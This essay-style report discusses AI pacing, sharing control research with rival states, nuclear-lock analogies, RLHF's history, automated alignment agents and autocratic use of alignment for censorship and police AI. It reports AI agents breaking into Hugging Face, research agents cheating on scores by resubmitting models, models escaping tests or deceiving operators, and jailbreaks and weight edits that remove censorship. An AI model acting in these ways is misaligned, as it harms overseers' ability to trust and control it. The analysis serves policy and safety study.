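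Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why somebody worried about disaster might still keep going. If you think AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well when your own company develops it quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Slowing control research would probably lower the 80 percent figure more than the 60 percent one, because a careful company makes more use of control methods. It would weaken Anthropic's reason for staying in the race, but not a careless rival's.

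Others doubt that Anthropic's example does much good. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also induces others to race towards superintelligence. Another commenter on the forum wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot easily check this. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies.

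Visible failures can also slow less cautious companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced his company to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI. In the same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries.

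### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a warhead from launching or detonating until its operators enter a secret code, which they would receive only in a crisis. The lock makes unauthorised use less likely but could delay an authorised launch. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower preferred speed. He allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion in case they could not reach him, though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by mistake.

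Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma.

A lock on a rival's nuclear warhead protects everyone within the weapon's range, so states have a reason to share the technology even with rivals. American officials let the Soviet Union know about their locks in the 1960s. But the United States refused to help China with such locks in the 1990s, and it withheld them from Pakistan when it helped the country guard its arsenal after 2001. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American hardware might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A ruler offered a foreign AI safety system would have the same worry.

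The case against sharing rests on risk compensation. A government that trusts its locks has less to fear from a rebellious officer, so it can spread its warheads among more units and keep them ready to fire. Feaver and Emerson Niou's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996) also analyses how helping a new nuclear state may prevent an accident but may encourage other countries to build weapons by reducing the penalty for doing so.

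Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines when such transfers succeed and emphasises the complexity of the technology. Engineers can explain the idea of a coded lock in a conversation, but advanced safeguards depend on practical knowledge that passes between people who have worked together and trust each other. Those relationships take years to build. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), scientific cooperation between the two countries followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and nuclear cooperation came soon after, with China eager to learn from a far more advanced partner. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official cooperation, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit that helped host a meeting of experts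 from both countries there in July 2026.

Nuclear locks are comparable to only some methods of controlling AI. They let a leader prevent a launch, but an officer ordered to launch can still refuse. Training a police AI to obey its minister removes the possibility of refusal. An off-switch is more like a nuclear lock, because it can stop the AI from acting but cannot make it clear protesters from a square. Democracies could give an autocracy methods for stopping AI while withholding methods for making it obey.

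This would lead to some risk compensation. A minister with a reliable off-switch would be more willing to install a police AI, just as a general with good locks might deploy more warheads. Unlike a warhead, a capable AI might also try to get around its own controls.

### What rivals could share

Sharing AI safety research with a rival can help it build more capable systems, reveal secrets about the sharer's own systems, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example through access to a test site. If the rival is an autocracy, the research might also help its ruler make AI obey him.

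Research on verification meets all four standards fairly well. An AI treaty would need proof that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model. Such proof would make it easier to agree on a joint slowdown, without making anyone's AI more obedient.

Reports of accidents are also worth sharing between rival countries. If one country's AI escapes from a test or deceives its operators, telling the other country makes its ruler less likely to trust a similar system. The warning can reach him even if his own advisers are afraid to bring him bad news. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An account of how a model escaped may also teach someone how to make another model escape, so governments would have to leave out some details.

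Tests for hidden aims are harder to judge, since they could frighten a ruler but could also help his engineers repair the AI. Sharing research on alignment training is the most doubtful case. It might prevent a catastrophe that would kill people in every country, but it also gives the ruler much of what he needs to replace his officers. If he would deploy the AI anyway, sharing the research is the better choice in Stafford and colleagues' model, because it makes a disaster less likely and cannot change his decision. But the model counts only shared disasters and lost contests. It leaves out the freedom of the ruler's own subjects, who could be worse off with a safe police AI than with one that did not work.

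Sharing could also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology in return for other technical knowledge from the leader. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, since each would lose the benefits by cheating. They find that when the prize for winning the race is large, the pact holds only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. A democracy might offer advanced medical AI to a dictator who agreed not to build armies of autonomous weapons. The agreement would protect his own people only if it also covered his police, and he would probably give up weapons aimed at foreigners more readily than the machines that kept him in power.

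## Can control research be slowed, and would autocracies notice?

If an autocrat won't negotiate away the AI systems that keep him in power, other countries could try to deny him research on how to control them. This works only if someone can slow that research, the slowdown affects his engineers, and the methods they already have are inadequate.

Charities, universities and governments could stop paying for control research, but companies would continue because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, they earn more from AI that serves the people who pay for it. Suppose, for illustration, that companies do 80 percent of control research and everybody else stops. Results that would have taken ten years would then take twelve and a half. If companies hire enough people to replace half of the lost work, the delay shrinks to about 13 months.

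### How a safety method became a product

The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard form of learning from feedback. Engineers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

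Equal scores give A 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives it 73 percent. The engineers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who wanted to make advanced AI safe, first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a first step towards using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with feedback from real people rather than simulated feedback. OpenAI published the first results that year, and Christiano's team later applied the method to language models. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

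That month, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought companies could have made chatbots nearly as useful by training them on good sample conversations, and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate their models for longer, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. He said that keeping AI bad at doing what people want in order to delay it was like opposing a better tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would turn against them.

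In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. A defender of the research replied that people were mainly impressed by the free, convenient chat window and by how much the underlying models had improved. The critic then put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and the defender accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 percent, which could bring AGI one or two weeks closer. The critic expected a larger effect because the new money would go more directly into AGI.

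Neither side could isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The defender had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better, but the two models may also have learned from different data. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's misbehaving chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but relied on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

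If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers could not have delayed it much by refusing to work on it. If ChatGPT depended on RLHF, companies had a strong financial incentive to develop it. A boycott might still have gained some time. The critic observed that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only companies focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

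### Research with fewer researchers

A boycott would have had the most effect when a new method depended on a few people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead used AI agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known failures in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). The failures included deception, power seeking, flattery, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

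For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their findings on a forum, but could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored each method on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

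(score after − score before)/(perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 40 to 70 out of 100 would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they could not win by improving the model on only one test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

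For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, and the humans cost $150. At that price, five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips.

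In an early test on a leading model, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. That version had been through some alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual process. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples.

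Companies that can use such agents are less vulnerable to a boycott by human researchers, at least where people already know how to measure the failure. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work or that nobody has yet thought to test for. The agents also need monitoring, since reviewers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

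*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing alignment research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of the work consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Developers would then trust an AI that was not aligned. A boycott could therefore slow the search for hidden failures while agents kept fixing the visible ones. Fixing visible failures is the work most likely to give a ruler false confidence.

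### What reaches an autocracy

Chen and colleagues have published their code. About three quarters of the agents' methods trained the small model partly on its own answers, and none used a stronger model as a teacher. An autocracy cut off from American AI could apply these methods to any model whose weights it had, but it would need a capable research agent to discover new methods.

An autocracy can download the weights of an aligned model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose makers also release the training data and code. A ruler's staff can use an open-weight model without knowing how its makers aligned it, because the weights already contain the results of that training. In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases, every entry from February to August 2026 is Chinese.

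The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. Companies may have stronger models they have not released. Both comparisons also measure capability, so a model three months behind could be further behind in how reliably it obeys.

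Secrecy could still cause a long delay if it held. Suppose a ruler's engineers need nine units of progress in control research before they can trust a police AI. They make one unit a year themselves and learn two from foreign publications, so they need three years. If all the foreign work stayed secret, they would need nine years. But if each foreign result leaked after a year, they would need only three years and eight months. The strategy also depends on how much of the research is foreign, and China has been giving its own companies reasons to do more control research.

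### Why Chinese companies need control research

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and banned content that incites subversion. A company that cannot make its chatbot comply risks losing access to the Chinese market, so companies need ways to control their chatbots' output.

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 kinds of risk in training data and output, from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all these risks. To test a model, the company should have at least 2,000 questions covering these risks, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

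The company also needs at least 500 questions that its model should answer, including some on China's political system, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so it cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects without saying the wrong thing, which requires finer control than a list of banned words can provide.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The standard's American translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. But the authorities seem to want more testing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that they had begun building their own benchmark to evaluate models for problems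 such as data leaks and false answers.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI all need to control their models, but they have not all used that control in the same way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested four models on 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Human reviewers found Communist Party propaganda in 94 percent of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78 percent of those from DeepSeek. Z.AI's GLM gave mostly accurate answers.

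If foreign researchers slowed down, Chinese companies would still have to satisfy their regulators. Much of their work would be training models to avoid forbidden topics, which is of limited use for running a police force. But the same methods could train a model to obey a minister.

### Good enough for a censor

*Position*, which was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out how a censor could use alignment methods that already exist. Engineers can intervene at three stages:

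| Stage | What engineers need | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: remove unwanted material from the data | The whole training process, with very high computing costs | The model never learns the material |
| After initial training: use feedback or written principles | The weights and moderate to high computing power | Lasts, but further training can undo it |
| In use: add hidden instructions or filters | Access to the running system and little computing power | Easy to change, but shallow |

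Chinese developers have used all three. They filter training data for banned keywords, and the party's main newspaper has built a collection of approved text for them to train on. Regulators reportedly make companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, far more than the national standard's minimum, and about half concern political ideology and criticism of the party. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, found that it sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

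Censorship can spread to models whose makers never intended it. According to *Position*, Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because the Chinese government heavily influenced the text they learned the language from.

These tools are crude. When Elon Musk wanted his chatbot Grok to reflect his politics, changes to its hidden instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", quickly altered its tone but also led it to praise Hitler. Censorship is also hard to maintain once a company has published a model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers have made DeepSeek-R1 answer forbidden questions without much loss of its other abilities, either by training it on uncensored answers or by editing the parameters most closely linked to censorship. A ministry running a model on its own computers would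 not have this problem, since the public could not alter its copy.

A censor can tolerate these failures. If a model gives a forbidden answer one time in ten, he can block it with a filter or punish whoever shares it, and most people will still hear the official version. Control research has therefore already given autocrats a useful tool for censorship, and slowing the research now cannot take that tool away.

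Commanding armed force is harder. Suppose an operation requires 50 correct decisions in a row. An AI that gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the pass rate in the Chinese standard, completes the operation about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. A robot that fires on the wrong crowd or on a government minister also does more damage than a wrong answer about history.

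But some operations can succeed even if not every decision goes as planned. Suppose 100 robots advance on a square and each has an independent 10 percent chance of stopping. The chance that at least 80 keep going is more than 99.9 percent, and 80 are probably enough to clear the square. Soldiers are a stronger check because they hold back together and for a reason, as many did in Dhaka. Robots that run the same model might also stop together, if one flaw affects them all. In that case there would be a 10 percent chance that none advanced, and the minister would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

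People on the square could also try to cause such a failure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that robots controlled by language models are vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules. Anyone who can communicate with a model can attempt one, whereas retraining it requires special access, and altering its internal workings usually requires the weights. The minister's engineers would have the weights, so they could use all of these techniques. They would still have to prevent jailbreaks by everyone else, which chatbot companies have not managed despite years of effort.

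Neither *Position* nor Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung test an AI in command of a police force. The gap between what works for censorship and what would work for such a force is the part of the problem that slower research could still affect. Companies also want to close this gap, because products such as delivery robots and AI accountants must make long series of decisions correctly and ignore strangers who try to trick them.

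### Which research helps a ruler least

Researchers could try to avoid the work that would help a minister most, but the ten failures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggest this would be difficult. An AI that ignores hidden instructions is more useful to him because sympathisers cannot slip orders into the reports it reads. An AI that seeks less power is safer for him to install. Research on social bias, such as stereotypes about women or minorities, would help him much less, but it would also do little to prevent an AI takeover.

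Robustness research looks less promising once dictatorships are considered. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour it partly because it could stop people from misusing AI through jailbreaks. Under a dictator, however, the person using a jailbreak may be a student who wants to read about a massacre, or a demonstrator trying to make a police robot stop. *Position* reports the view that jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like software for getting around internet censorship. Terrorists can use the same jailbreaks, so keeping models vulnerable would be a dangerous way to protect dissidents. But making models robust would take a tool away from the dictator's opponents.

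Methods for inspecting models also help both auditors and censors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found patterns inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to alignment with the Chinese government, and tested how these patterns affected answers to 30 sensitive questions. Auditors could use such a method to expose censorship that a company had denied, but the company could also use it to find where its censorship was weak.

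Institutional measures avoid more of the tradeoff between misuse and takeover risks than technical research does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that independent assessments before deployment, legal liability and slower AI races can reduce both risks. They think misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden takeover does, since a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome any institutions in its way. These measures would help most in countries where the ruler does not appoint the assessors.

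### What secrecy costs, and who would keep the secrets

Researchers who cannot avoid dangerous work could keep it secret. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a first, weak indication of how much this would hinder others. In one run on flattery, agents without the initial survey of published research achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4 percent for agents with it. Agents that kept the survey but lost internet access did no detectably worse. Each condition was a single run, and the underlying model had presumably learned from many published papers during training. Still, agents without the survey got about 70 percent as far, so withholding future papers might slow a rival's agents without stopping them.

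Agents rely heavily on published ideas when they have them. In work on flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on earlier research. Secrecy would therefore be most effective for a method that was new and hard to guess, and would achieve very little for variations on RLHF, which engineers have known about since 2017.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when somebody misuses alignment. *Position* says outsiders can seldom find out which values a company has trained into its model, or how. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that more disclosure would give companies better reasons to be careful and help outsiders hold them accountable. If developers kept all their methods secret, fewer people would be able to catch an executive who trained a model to be loyal to him.

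A developer could instead publish what it wants its model to do and the model's test results, and show its training methods and data only to independent auditors. *Position* regards auditors' access as the minimum and notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires companies to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. This would preserve some scrutiny in a democracy. For a company beyond the reach of the law, or a state that is itself the censor, *Position* recommends testing the model from outside by asking it many questions and comparing its answers. Such tests can detect propaganda but would be much less likely to detect a loyalty that appears only when a ruler gives a particular order.

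Auditors, developers and officials would all have to keep control methods secret, and methods are harder to guard than model weights because people can carry them in their heads. If 500 people know a method and each has an independent 0.2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 63 percent. Restricting the method to 50 people lowers the chance to about 10 percent. But those 50 would be the only people who knew how to make AI reliably obedient, and nobody else could check whose orders the AI was being trained to follow.
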